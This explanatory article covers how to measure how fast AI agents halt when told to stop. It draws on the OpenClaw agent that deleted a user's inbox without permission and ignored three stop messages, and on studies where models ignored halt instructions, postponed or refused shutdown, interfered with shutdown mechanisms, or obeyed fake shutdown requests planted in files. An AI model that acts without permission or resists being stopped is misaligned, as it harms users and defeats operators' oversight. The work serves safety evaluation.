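# How to measure how quickly an AI agent halts when told to stop

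## Stopping a person and stopping an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by running commands on a computer, reading the results and running more commands, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. When told to stop, an agent may halt at once, finish its current step, or continue to the end of the task. Its stop latency is the time from a defined stop signal to a defined halt. Psychologists have studied a similar quantity in people for more than forty years, using a laboratory exercise called the stop-signal task, and much of what they learned about measuring it also applies to AI agents.

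Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, documented a slow stop on 23 February 2026, when she posted screenshots of an agent deleting her email. The agent was OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a language model access to a user's mail, calendar and other services. Yue had asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to. It started deleting anyway. Willison (2026) preserved her posts and a description of the screenshots. At 6:00 PM Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". Commands kept appearing on the screen throughout, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She could not halt the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. *AI tool OpenClaw wipes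 the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that she killed the processes there.

Two separate things went wrong. First, the agent lost the instruction to ask first. Yue attributed this to compaction, in which software condenses the older part of a conversation that has outgrown the amount of text a model can take in at once, and details can drop out. Her instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was far bigger. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she called this a "rookie mistake". The second failure, which is the one that matters here, was that the agent did not stop after three messages that any person would read as "stop".

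Yue's screenshots allow only a crude measurement of stop latency. The clock shows whole minutes, so between one and three minutes passed from "Do not do that" to "STOP OPENCLAW", and the agent was still working. She then killed it, so nobody can tell how long it would have continued, and the screenshots give only a lower bound on the latency.

### What the agent is doing when the stop arrives

The software around the model, called the harness, probably explains those minutes. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes how the company's coding agent works, places a loop "at the heart of every AI agent". The harness takes the user's request and assembles the text to send to the model. The model sends back text that may contain a tool call, which is a request to do something such as search a mailbox or run a command. The harness, not the model, runs the call, adds the result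 to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. This repeats until the model returns an answer with no tool call or the harness ends the loop.

Some tool calls start a sub-agent, a second loop with its own task. In OpenClaw, according to langcraft-flux's *The Agent Loop*, a sub-agent runs in its own session with its own context, and the parent agent receives the final reply as though a user had typed it.

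The model receives no input while a tool is running, so a typed "stop" goes to the harness first. The harness can end the loop itself, or it can treat the message as more conversation and pass it to the model at the next opportunity, in which case the model still has to comply.

The second route can be slow. Under the current default in OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, when an ordinary message arrives mid-run, the harness finishes every tool call in the batch the model requested before adding the message to the text for the next model call. Two other settings hold the message until the entire run is over. That could take a long time, because the default limit in OpenClaw's *Agent loop* is 48 hours for a single model attempt, and a run can include several attempts. A fourth setting aborts the run as soon as the message arrives.

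In January 2026 the default was one of the slow settings. OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), a derivative project's copy of the OpenClaw document, describes a default in which incoming messages wait until the run ends and then go to the model together. If Yue kept that default, her messages sat in a queue while the agent continued deleting. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because she did not post her settings.

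Later events fit it, though. Commenters told Yue that a bare "stop" would have worked, because the harness checks for that exact message and aborts the run without consulting the model. None of her three wordings was a bare "stop". The day after her post, OpenClaw's developers added two of them in test release 2026.2.24, without mentioning Yue: "stop openclaw", with or without exclamation marks, and the exact phrase "do not do that". The list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now also includes the third, "stop don't do anything".

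A stop command can fail even when the harness recognises it. Openclaw Newsletter (2026) listed a fix in June for a case in which "/stop" did nothing during a long compaction, because the compaction had never registered as an active run and could not receive an abort. Background processes that the agent has launched need a separate kill command. A steering message goes to the current run of one session, and a sub-agent has its own session. Law professor Oren Perez writes in *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) that stopping a system of this kind at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

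An operating regime is a state of the agent with its own stopping behaviour, such as generating text, waiting for a tool call, compacting a conversation or running sub-agents. A tester who sends every stop signal while the agent is generating text will learn only how it stops in that regime.

### One trial of the stop-signal task

The human test is much simpler. A participant sits at a screen with two keys. A green arrow appears, pointing left or right, and the participant presses the matching key as fast as possible. In the version that *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) recommends, an "XX" replaces the arrow a fraction of a second later on a quarter of trials, and the participant must not press anything. The interval between the arrow and the "XX" is the stop-signal delay (SSD). People usually manage to hold back when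 the SSD is short, but when it is long they have already started to press the key.

*On the ability to inhibit thought and action* (Logan and Cowan, 1984) gives the standard account of what happens in between, which is a race between two processes. The arrow starts a go process that ends in a key press, and the stop signal starts a stop process. The person presses the key if the go process finishes first and withholds the press if the stop process does.

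Suppose that on each of two trials the go process takes 500 milliseconds and the stop process takes 220. On the first trial, the "XX" appears 200 milliseconds after the arrow, so the stop process finishes at 420 and the participant doesn't press a key. On the second, the "XX" appears at 300, so the stop process would not finish until 520, and the participant presses the key at 500. The participant was equally quick to stop both times, but a tester who looked only at the outcomes would see one success and one failure.

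An experimenter can't measure the stop process's timing directly, because the computer records only key presses. After a failed stop, it has a press at 500 milliseconds, which gives the timing of the go process. After a successful stop, it has no press, so the experimenter knows that the stop process finished but not when.

Researchers therefore have to infer the latency of the stop process, which they call the stop-signal reaction time, or SSRT. When the stop signal comes later, people more often press the key despite it. The integration method estimates the SSRT from how often this happens and from reaction times on ordinary trials, which show how fast a press has to be to occur despite the signal. The method assumes that the going and stopping processes run independently, and Verbruggen and colleagues advise against computing an SSRT at all when the data clearly violate this assumption.

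They also warn of trials on which the stop signal never starts a stop process. Some people press the key even when the arrow and the stop signal appear at the same instant, when stopping should be easiest. These trigger failures make a person's stopping look slower than it is, because the usual methods assume that the stop process started but finished too late. Agents can have trigger failures too. If OpenClaw's harness did not recognise Yue's wordings, then all three of her messages were trigger failures, and aborting runs faster would not have saved any emails.

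Other parts of the human method apply less directly to agents. An agent runs on a computer that keeps logs, so even a successful stop often leaves a record of when the harness received the signal, when the agent ran its last command, and when the process exited. Where those records exist, the tester can subtract the time of the signal from the time of the last command or the exit, and doesn't need to estimate an SSRT. Estimating one is useful when the only record is whether some irreversible action happened, such as a payment going out. The race model then applies as it does to people, with the go time running from the start of the step to the payment.

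A person's trial also ends after one key press, whereas an agent's run can contain hundreds of steps, so an agent that fails to stop before one deletion moves on to the next.

### Whether it halts, how fast, and what it learns

People who ask whether an agent is "stoppable" may be asking any of three questions, and answering one does not answer the other two.

People may want to know whether an agent halts at all. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly eighty percent of the 1,213 he kept. For agentic systems, the missing element was mostly the technical capacity to stop them. The sample includes only incidents that somebody thought worth recording, so we can infer little from it about ordinary use. Legal requirements have also mostly addressed whether a system halts. The EU AI Act, in the passage Perez quotes, requires that high-risk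 systems have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a halt in a safe state, but the passage sets no time limit.

They may want to know how quickly an agent halts. Two agents can both stop every time they are told to, but one may halt within half a second and the other only after finishing a forty-minute script. The faster stop would have saved most of Yue's inbox.

A tester may also want to know whether the agent learns to avoid being stopped. In the research literature, following Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), an agent is "safely interruptible" if it keeps learning the original task as though no interruption would ever come again. In their example, a robot that learns from rewards can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn more by going out to carry boxes in. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and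 takes it indoors, which earns it nothing. This unintentionally gives the robot more reason to stay inside and sort. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, a common learning algorithm, is safely interruptible, and that a similar algorithm, Sarsa, becomes so with a simple change.

The robot in the rain may well halt as soon as somebody presses the button, so its stop latency could be very low even while it learns to avoid the places where people press buttons.

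Conversely, a safely interruptible agent can still be slow to stop, as Orseau and Armstrong's own mathematics shows. In their scheme, pressing the button takes effect at each step only with a certain probability, which starts below one so that interruptions do not keep the agent from exploring, and rises towards one over time. While that probability is one half, an operator who holds the button down waits two steps on average for the agent to obey. A step has no fixed length and could last a millisecond or an hour, so proving that an agent is safely interruptible does not establish how many seconds it will take to stop.

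### Ordinary days and freight trains

Stop latency varies from one stop to the next, so measuring it means describing a spread of times. Most of that description relies on three ideas from statistics, which a drive to the office can illustrate.

Suppose a commuter's route crosses a railway line. On 190 of 200 trips in a year, the barrier is up and the drive takes 8 to 12 minutes. On the other ten, a long freight train is passing and the drive takes 20 to 30 minutes. The average is about 11 minutes, and someone who saw only that figure couldn't tell that trains sometimes delay the drive.

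A percentile is the time that a given share of trips does not exceed. Half the trips take no more than about 10 minutes, so the 50th percentile is about 10 minutes. The 90th percentile is no more than 12 minutes, and none of the trips up to that point met a train. The 99th percentile is the time that 198 of the 200 trips do not exceed, and it falls among the freight-train days, well above 20 minutes. The trips near and beyond that point are the slow tail, which is the part of the spread that matters to someone driving to catch a flight.

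The year's trips also form a mixture distribution. Each trip has a 95 percent chance of coming from the barrier-up spread and a 5 percent chance of coming from the barrier-down spread. The full list of 200 trips describes the year well, but even a careful log from a week when the freight line was closed would not.

How quickly an agent stops may depend on its operating regime when the stop arrives. It may halt quickly if the model is writing text, but slowly if it is in the middle of a long tool call. The agent keeps acting until it halts, so slow stops leave it the most time to do damage. A single figure pooled across regimes may understate these slow stops, depending on which statistic is used and which trials are included.

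## Deciding when the clock starts and when the agent counts as halted

Timing a stop requires choosing a start and an end, and there are several candidates for both. An operator sends the stop message. The harness receives it and, unless it ends the run itself, passes it to the model. The model reads the message and decides what to do. At some point the agent issues its last action, such as a tool call, and some time after that the last effect occurs, such as when the final file is deleted or the final payment leaves the account.

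Suppose an operator sends a stop message at 0 seconds, while the agent is waiting for a tool call. The call returns at 45 seconds, and the model reads the message only then. At 48 seconds it replies that it has stopped. But the agent had queued a job on another machine earlier in the run, and that job makes its last write to a database at 75 seconds.

The stop latency is 3, 48 or 75 seconds, depending on the clock.

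| From | To | Seconds | What the interval measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator sends the stop | Model reads it | 45 | Delivery |
| Model reads the stop | Model says it has stopped | 3 | The model's response to the message |
| Operator sends the stop | Model says it has stopped | 48 | The operator's wait for an answer |
| Model says it has stopped | Last write | 27 | Work that outlasts the answer |
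| Operator sends the stop | Last write | 75 | How long the task could still change something |

For shutdown, the 75 seconds matter most, because the damage ends when the effects end. An engineer can use the shorter intervals to see where the time went, but they can mislead about what to fix. A faster model or harness would not make the last write happen sooner, because the job runs on its own. Only cancelling the job or blocking its writes would shorten the 75 seconds.

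*Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026) divides a stop more finely, into seven facts that run from the decision to stop to somebody's observation of the result. It is a single author's draft, submitted to the body that publishes internet standards, and has no official standing. Its central rule, that evidence for one fact does not prove the next, is still a good one for testers. For example, a record that the operator sent a stop does not prove that the harness received it, and a record that the harness applied the stop does not prove that the work ceased. If a stop must reach several places, such as a parent agent and two sub-agents, each needs its own evidence.

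### Starting the clock

The clock starts when the operator sends the stop message, so the measurement excludes the time the operator spends noticing a problem, deciding to intervene and typing the message. That time depends mostly on the person, though it may also depend on the machine, and a tester should measure it separately.

In an experiment modelled on partially automated cars, Bissett, Achyutuni and colleagues (2025, *Shared control impairs cognitive control*) studied people who shared the job of stopping with an automated system. The system often, but not always, stopped by itself. People who shared control with it were significantly slower to stop, even when it did not intervene. *Sharing control with a machine impairs human response inhibition*, the later preprint on this work, reports 40 participants.

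Nobody knows whether the same happens to someone who supervises an agent for an afternoon, which is very different from cancelling a quick movement. If it does, the operator of an agent that usually catches its own mistakes will respond more slowly when it misses one. If the operator in the example took 20 seconds to notice the trouble, the agent would work for 95 seconds after it went wrong, but 75 seconds would still be the correct stop latency.

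How long a stop takes to reach the agent depends on its route. By default, a typed message in OpenClaw waits behind the running tool call, and the documentation sets no deadline for that wait. If the model has requested several calls to run one after another, the harness finishes the current call and skips the rest, but calls running in parallel all finish. The documentation also warns that an acknowledgement of a sent message does not mean the running agent has taken it in, and that asking the agent to stop in ordinary language does not confirm that the work stopped. OpenClaw's stop commands use a separate route and report what happened.

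Other products also treat typed messages and stop controls differently. In Replit's *Message Queue*, the coding agent handles a queued message after it finishes its current turn, while a separate Stop control interrupts the work. A tester who measured only the Stop control would miss the delay after a typed "please stop", which a worried user may well send first. The definition of the start event should therefore include how the stop request is sent as well as the moment the clock starts.

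Psychologists have had trouble with delivery delays too. Stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) is measured from when the stop signal appears on the screen, so it includes the time the signal takes to travel from the eye to the brain and the time any change of plan takes to travel from the brain to the fingers. Thousands of publications have used SSRT, most of them as a measure of self-control.

Researchers recently estimated how much of the stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) is spent seeing the signal and moving. They lined up key presses by the time since the stop signal and looked for the first moment when presses became rarer than on ordinary trials. Any press before that moment came too early for the signal to affect it. In a new experiment with 37 participants, this unavoidable delay averaged 192 milliseconds for hand responses, out of an average SSRT of 266 milliseconds. The delay therefore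 made up roughly 70 percent of the measured stopping time, and it explained 40 percent of the differences between individuals.

The correction can reverse a conclusion. The same experiment also had people stop eye movements, and their SSRT was 92 milliseconds shorter for eyes than for hands. After the researchers subtracted the sensory and motor delay from each SSRT, the remaining time was 37 milliseconds longer for eyes.

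A comparison of two agents can go wrong in the same way. Suppose one harness delivers the stop message after 45 seconds and its model responds 3 seconds later, while another delivers it after 5 seconds and its model responds 20 seconds later. The totals are 48 and 25 seconds, so the second model looks quicker to comply, although it took nearly seven times as long to respond once it had the message. Before calling a model slow or reluctant to stop, an evaluator should measure how long the message took to reach it and how long its last action took to finish. Both times are easier to measure in agents than in people, because a harness can log them.

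The times in those logs may come from different clocks. In the 75-second example, the operator's phone might record the sending, the harness's computer the reading and the reply, and a database server the last write. If the phone runs two seconds ahead of the other two machines, the 3-second interval stays correct because one clock recorded both ends, but the times measured from the sending shrink from 48 and 75 seconds to 46 and 73. An agent that halts within half a second would appear to have halted before anyone told it to. Abak requires anyone who reports a latency between two observers to state how they synchronised their clocks. A tester can avoid part of the problem by sending the stops from a script on the harness's computer, but the result then leaves out the time a message takes to arrive from the operator's phone.

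### Stopping the clock

The end of a stop is harder to define, because the most convenient signs of it can come too early.

Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, interrupted a harness four seconds into a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported that the command was "aborted before completion", but in all three runs the command kept running and finished its work. A tester who stopped the clock at the report would have recorded a latency of almost zero, when the true latency was about 26 seconds. Using the last request to the model as the end event would have given the same wrong answer, because the harness sent no new request after the interruption.

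A time limit also failed to stop a command. In a single run, Joshi gave a command three seconds, and the harness reported that it had timed out. The command kept running until it finished its work, holding up the agent for 45 seconds. When Joshi killed the whole harness abruptly, the running command died with it all three times. But the harness exiting is not a dependable sign that work has stopped. In 15 of 88 runs, processes started by its tools were still alive one second after it exited. Joshi built the harness and tested it mostly with a simulated model, so these numbers are weak evidence about other products. They do show that an agent's work can continue after its status is "aborted", "timed out" or "exited".

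Part of the reason is that many cancellations are only requests. Agents often connect to their tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. According to its documentation for the Ruby programming language, the software does not forcibly end a tool's code, so a long-running tool has to check for the cancellation and exit early. The server then sends no reply to the cancelled request, so the operator can't tell from the lack of a reply whether the tool stopped immediately or ran to the end.

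Companies that run models for others may need time to cancel as well. According to OpenAI's *Cancel batch*, a large group of requests submitted together can stay "cancelling" for up to ten minutes before it becomes "cancelled". The separate statuses let a tester distinguish the request to cancel from the end of the work. *Airlock* (2026), which compares the stop controls of several agent systems, found weaker guarantees elsewhere. Under A2A, a protocol through which agents hand tasks to one another, an agent attempts to cancel a task "but success is not guaranteed". In Microsoft's AutoGen framework, a cancellation can end some tools midway, but others run to completion.

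Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested this systematically in six widely used open-source frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents. Khan started from three assumptions an operator would naturally make: while a run is waiting for approval, nothing that needs approval should happen; if the operator rejects an action, it should never happen; and once the operator has seen a cancellation or timeout take effect, the run should cause no further effects. Khan then wrote small programs, without a language model, that checked each assumption by recording when an effect occurred.

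None of the six frameworks met all of them. Five could pause for approval before an action, but in all five, an action running alongside the paused one could take effect during the pause, so a later rejection could not prevent it. In all six, at least one kind of tool could finish its work after the caller had seen the cancellation. Timeouts varied more. Some frameworks reported a timeout before the effect arrived, while one did not report it until the late work had finished. Another did not allow a time limit on a tool that it could not interrupt, which is inconvenient for developers but not misleading.

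In several Python frameworks, a tool written in one style stopped cleanly when cancelled, but a tool that did the same job and was written in another style ran to the end. An operator never sees this difference. A tester who tries only one kind of tool may therefore find that cancellation works when it would fail for another kind.

Khan also ran the approval test with live models to see whether they would produce the combination of actions that causes the problem. Four models each made 300 runs across three tasks, and in 215 of the 1,200 runs an action took effect while the agent was supposed to be waiting for a person to approve it. The count was 133 for GPT-4o, 56 for Llama 3.3 70B, 26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for DeepSeek's chat model. The framework carried out the risky combination every time a model produced it, so the models differed only in how often they did so.

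Khan chose tasks that tend to provoke the problem, so the overall figure of 18 percent is not an estimate for ordinary use. On an independent set of customer-service tasks, models mostly gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. The four models Khan tested are also well behind the current best, and newer ones may combine actions more or less often. However, the flaw is in the frameworks, so a better model would not remove it. Khan removed it in these tests by adding a separate program that every action had to pass through before taking effect. With that program in place, no agent acted during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs.

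### Proving that nothing more will happen

If the usual signs are unreliable, a tester needs to know what would count as proof. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a condition called "quiescence", which means that the task's authority can no longer produce any new effect. The condition is "root-scoped", meaning that it applies to one original grant of permission, the root, from which the agent and its helpers derived their permissions. Work that has valid permission from elsewhere may continue.

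In their main example, an agent has placed a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. The operator cancels the task and receives a confirmation, then revokes the agent's credential and watches its process exit. All three observations are accurate, but the queue has already accepted the message, so a worker on another machine can still act on the reservation.

An agent's work may continue after a service acknowledges a cancellation, a process exits or a credential is revoked. The acknowledgment shows only that one service accepted the request or tried to carry it out. The exit shows that one program has ended, but tasks it created elsewhere may still be running. A revoked credential stops working at the services that check it, but the agent may have already used it to obtain other credentials, and a service that has accepted a job may never check again.

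Zhu and Wang's solution withdraws the original permission, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it, and puts a fence at every point where an effect could occur. The fences reject anything that relies on the withdrawn permission. The protocol must also account for every message in transit and every effect that got through before the fences were in place.

They tested the parts separately, using the same late effect each time. With only an acknowledged cancellation, the effect went through in both runs. It also went through in the one run where they withdrew the permission but installed no fence. When they did both, the fence rejected the effect in both runs. The tests ran on a local system with harmless records standing in for real effects, so they support the logic of the design rather than its performance with outside services. Even on a local system, the guarantee holds only if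 every route to an effect is on the list of things to fence.

The protocol gives one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that the evidence is complete and rules out further effects under the withdrawn permission. "Not quiescent" means that somebody has found something that can still cause effects, such as a message in transit. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing or contradictory, for instance because a service does not expose its queue. Neither waiting nor the agent's own statement that it has stopped is enough to change either of the last two verdicts to "quiescent".

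In the constructed example, the verdict at 50 seconds, just after the model has reported that it stopped, depends on whether the tester can see the queue. If the queue is visible, it shows that the job is still there, so the task is not quiescent. If the queue is hidden, the verdict is indeterminate. At 80 seconds the job has made its last write, but five quiet seconds do not prove that. The tester needs a record that the job finished or a fence that would block another write, and the same for anything else the agent started. Abak similarly requires a claim that no effect occurred to state what the observer was watching for and over what period.

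The verdict also determines how to record the latency. If the task is quiescent, the latency is 75 seconds, even if the proof arrives at 90 seconds. The operator had to wait the extra 15 seconds to be sure. If the verdict is anything else, 75 seconds is only a lower limit, and the run belongs with those whose observation ended before the agent halted, including runs that never halt.

### Choosing between seconds, actions and irreversible effects

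Seconds are the natural unit when harm grows with time, as when an agent is running up a bill for rented computers, or when the operator has a deadline. They are less useful for comparing agents on different hardware, because an agent that takes two more steps after being told to stop has a longer latency in seconds on a slower machine, even though it is equally obedient on both.

The tester can avoid this by counting the tool calls or model requests that begin after the stop. Joshi recommends numbering requests in order instead of comparing their timestamps, because a request that arrives in the same millisecond as the stop can otherwise be put in the wrong order. But a count doesn't show how much each action does. In the 75-second example, the model issues no new action after it reads the stop, so its count from that point is zero, even if the queued job deletes dozens of files in the meantime.

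When each effect does separate damage, the tester should count irreversible effects. In one of Khan's demonstrations, a tool sent a real web request that reached a local test server about half a second before the operator's scripted rejection. Half a second would be an excellent stop latency for most purposes, but if the action had been a large payment, the rejection would have come too late to prevent it. *Airlock* reports both times and counts. In a stress test with 63 agents, it counted 9, 59 and 11 tainted effects after the alert when the agents were spread over 16, 32 and 63 sites, respectively, so spreading them over more sites did not always increase the damage.

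Counting effects requires a rule for when an effect has happened. Khan uses the commit point, the moment after which the tool can no longer undo the action by itself. An email counts when the tool hands it over for delivery, not when the tool drafts it or when the recipient reads it. The same rule determines when the clock stops. If the tool hands over the last email at 60 seconds and it arrives at 90, the agent's last effect was at 60 seconds.

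A tester can get all three measures from the same runs if the log numbers every action, records the time of every commit point and marks which effects are irreversible. The tester then doesn't have to choose a unit before running the trials.

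## What tests of AI agents have measured so far

Researchers have run tens of thousands of trials in which an AI agent is told to stop while working on a task. Nearly all recorded whether the agent stopped but not when. In a few studies, researchers counted the commands or words the agent produced after an interruption. Most of the studies that measured the delay in seconds tested how long a voice model takes to fall silent when somebody talks over it.

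### Asking a working agent to halt

The most detailed test of tool-using agents appears in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, June 2026). Munirathinam designed the Recuse Signal, a standard message that a server can send to ask an AI agent to leave or stop. The message is ordinary text, so an agent can ignore it.

In Experiment 2, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had to check a server's health and write a summary. They chose their own commands, typically one each for disk space, memory, load and the busiest programs. After the first or second command, Munirathinam sent a halt telling the agent to issue no further commands and return control to its operator. In 20 runs, the halt appeared at the end of the latest command's output. In another 20, it appeared in the prompt, as a message in the conversation.

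No agent stopped in any of the 40 runs. In the 20 runs where the instruction to halt was in the command output, no agent mentioned it in its final message, so the agents apparently missed it. In the 20 where it was in the prompt, every agent noticed it but carried on, usually mentioning it only after finishing the check and writing the summary. In stop-signal task terms, all 40 runs look like trigger failures, because nothing suggests that a stop process ever started.

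The agents ran about 2.5 further commands on average after being told to halt. No agent halted, so this average measures how much work was left, not stop latency in actions. The check took four commands, and Munirathinam gave the halt instruction equally often after the first, which left three to run, and after the second, which left two. If the check had taken forty commands, the same agents would presumably have run about 38 more.

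Another 20 runs, in which the agent was not told to halt, revealed a scoring mistake. The first scoring rule counted any final message containing the word "recuse" as an acknowledgement, so it wrongly flagged one of these runs. The server account was called "recuse-demo", and the word could therefore appear in any list of running programs.

Experiment 4 repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from another company. The halt instruction always appeared in the command output, after the second command. Gemini stopped in 16 of 20 runs, and GPT-4o-mini again stopped in 0 of 20. Gemini finished the check in all ten runs without a halt instruction, so it was not just giving up early. In the 16 runs where it stopped, Gemini ran no further commands, but the score doesn't show how many seconds passed before it gave its final answer.

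In Experiment 3, agents saw a message at login that the server was off limits. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in 20 of 20 runs and Gemini in 11 of 20, which reverses their ranking for stopping after they had started. A tester therefore can't use how often an agent withdraws at the start to measure how well it stops later.

Munirathinam also cites earlier work by Palisade Research, which found that several models would interfere with a shutdown mechanism to finish their task.

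OpenAI released GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in 2024, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025. Newer models have replaced all three, so these rates are a poor guide to how current agents behave.

### Ending the loop instead of asking

Munirathinam then tried a stop that did not depend on the model following the instruction. The harness checked every tool result for the halt message and ended the agent's loop as soon as it found one. The six models, which worked on a simulated task, were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

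The harness stopped all 120 runs that contained a halt, with no tool actions afterward, and ended none of the 60 runs without one. When the same models had to stop by themselves, they did so in 28 of 120 runs. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its runs, and none of the other five models stopped in more than 5 of 20. The 92 runs that continued produced 195 further actions, about two each.

The perfect score is expected, because a harness that finds the halt message is almost certain to end its own loop. Munirathinam calls it an engineering validation for that reason. The score also doesn't show that the agent stops quickly, because the message arrives with a tool's result and the harness can't detect it until the tool returns. A run could record zero further actions and still take a long time to halt.

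### Judging the next reply

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues ran a larger, more recent test on newer models in *ShutdownMod* (October 2026). They took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off at a chosen point, inserted a shutdown request and looked at what a model did next. They used 50 tasks from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions with real developers). They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

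The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask the harness to check that the request carried the trusted operator's signature. Any response that amounted to carrying on counted as non-compliance. Overall non-compliance rates were 0.8 percent on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. The highest rate for any model was 11.7 percent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench.

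The signature check seems to have made a large difference. In a smaller set of runs without it, Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench was 47.5 percent. Kimi K3's rate rose from 3.9 to 29.1 percent, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0 to 23.0 percent. Some models that look disobedient may instead be treating the request as possibly fake.

Agents may have good reason to doubt a message telling them to stop. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests, which the agent should have ignored, in files and query results that it read during its task. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests, and Fable 5 stopped for one. Munirathinam's halt message arrived in a similar way, through command output. An agent that ignores such a message may be resisting what looks like an attack, so a fair test of stopping needs to use a channel that the agent has reason to trust.

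*ShutdownMod* provides little information about speed because it scores how a model responds to the request, not when the model stops working. A model that postpones its shutdown to save a file gets the same score as one that refuses outright. Kimi once confirmed that the request was genuine and then postponed, explaining that "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted", but it might have halted one step later. Among the non-compliant SWE-chat replies whose reasons the researchers classified, 18.5 percent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

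The position of the request in the recording is measured in messages, not time. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 percent near the start of the recordings to 1.2 percent near the end, partly because more models claimed to be nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked at 4.5 percent around the middle and fell to 1.9 percent at the end. Every request on these two benchmarks arrived when the model was ready to read it, never during a long tool call, so the results leave out delivery delays.

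The seven models were GPT-5.6-Sol, Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 27B, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Developers have already released successors to at least the first four.

### Requests to hurry up or change course

Some studies of "interruptible" AI involve no request to stop work. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026; first posted in October 2025) covers cases where the user wants an answer sooner. Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. The researchers cut this working off at points between 10 and 90 percent of its usual length and made the model answer immediately.

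The researchers measured how much the models wrote after each cut-off in tokens, which are fragments of words, because server delays would have distorted times in seconds. After early cut-offs on hard problems, the final answers were sometimes ten times their normal length. The models had closed their reasoning section but kept reasoning in the answer, often in code comments when the task was programming. At 50 tokens per second, an extra 5,000 tokens would take another 100 seconds, which a tester would miss by stopping the clock when the reasoning section closed.

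A gentler instruction to answer faster usually shortened the output of Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B but had little effect on Magistral Small 1.2. When the instruction came near the end of the reasoning, it sometimes lengthened the output because the models spent tokens considering it. On harder problems, some models abandoned their reasoning almost immediately and gave wrong answers. Newer models have since surpassed all three, and the study did not test agents running tools.

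*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, April 2026) introduced InterruptBench, which tests whether an agent can adapt to changed instructions. In each of its 165 web tasks, such as shopping or editing a site, the user adds, corrects or withdraws a requirement about 60 percent of the way through. The agent has to continue with the revised task, so an agent that halted would usually fail.

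Their way of presenting the results would suit stop latency well, though. They plotted the share of runs that had succeeded by each action after the interruption. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in about 50 percent of runs within 10 actions and 55 percent within 30. Mistral Large 3 reached only about 23 percent within 30. A similar curve for stop requests would show the share of runs in which the agent had halted after one action, two actions and so on. If it levelled off at 80 percent, the agent would not have halted by the end of the test in the other 20 percent of runs.

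The six models were Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5, a large Qwen3 model, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Large 3. Most now have successors, including the DeepSeek and Qwen models in *ShutdownMod*.

*Knowing When to Stop* (October 2026) comes closer to a distribution of stopping times, but nobody tells the agent to stop. A coding agent meets an obstacle it can't remove, and the researchers count its steps from the first sufficient evidence of the obstacle to the end of the run. They show the whole spread of these counts. However, in their main comparison, an 80-step cap ended 1,454 of the 4,271 baseline runs, so for about a third of these runs the count is only a lower bound on how long the agent would have continued. The plotted spreads include the capped runs at the count they had reached, which makes the slowest agents look quicker than they were.

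### Timing voice models in seconds

Speech researchers have measured stop latency directly. A full-duplex voice model can listen while it speaks, so a user can interrupt it. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, July 2025) measured the time from when the user began to talk to when the model went quiet. In a set of 200 interruptions, the average was 0.23 seconds for GPT-4o Realtime, 1.16 for Moshi, 1.42 for Freeze-Omni, 2.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Live and 2.25 for Amazon's Nova Sonic. The commercial models tested are now old.

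GPT-4o was fast partly because it stopped for almost any sound. When a stranger was talking in the background, it went quiet in 0.18 seconds, and in 93 percent of those trials it answered the stranger. Nova Sonic continued with what it had been saying in 71 percent of real interruptions, so many of its recorded stops were probably pauses.

Newer results show more of the spread. In *DuplexAct*, Dong, Tan and colleagues (October 2026) reported the median and interquartile range for ten models. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the results, so a small one means the model is consistent. The team tested the four commercial models between 6 and 13 September 2026.

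| Model | Stopped when interrupted | Median (seconds) | Interquartile range (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 100% | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 100% | 1.74 | 0.31 |
| Grok Voice | 100% | 2.37 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 100% | 2.41 | 0.82 |
| Moshi | 98.0% | 0.96 | 1.97 |
| Freeze-Omni | 94.7% | 1.80 | 3.37 |
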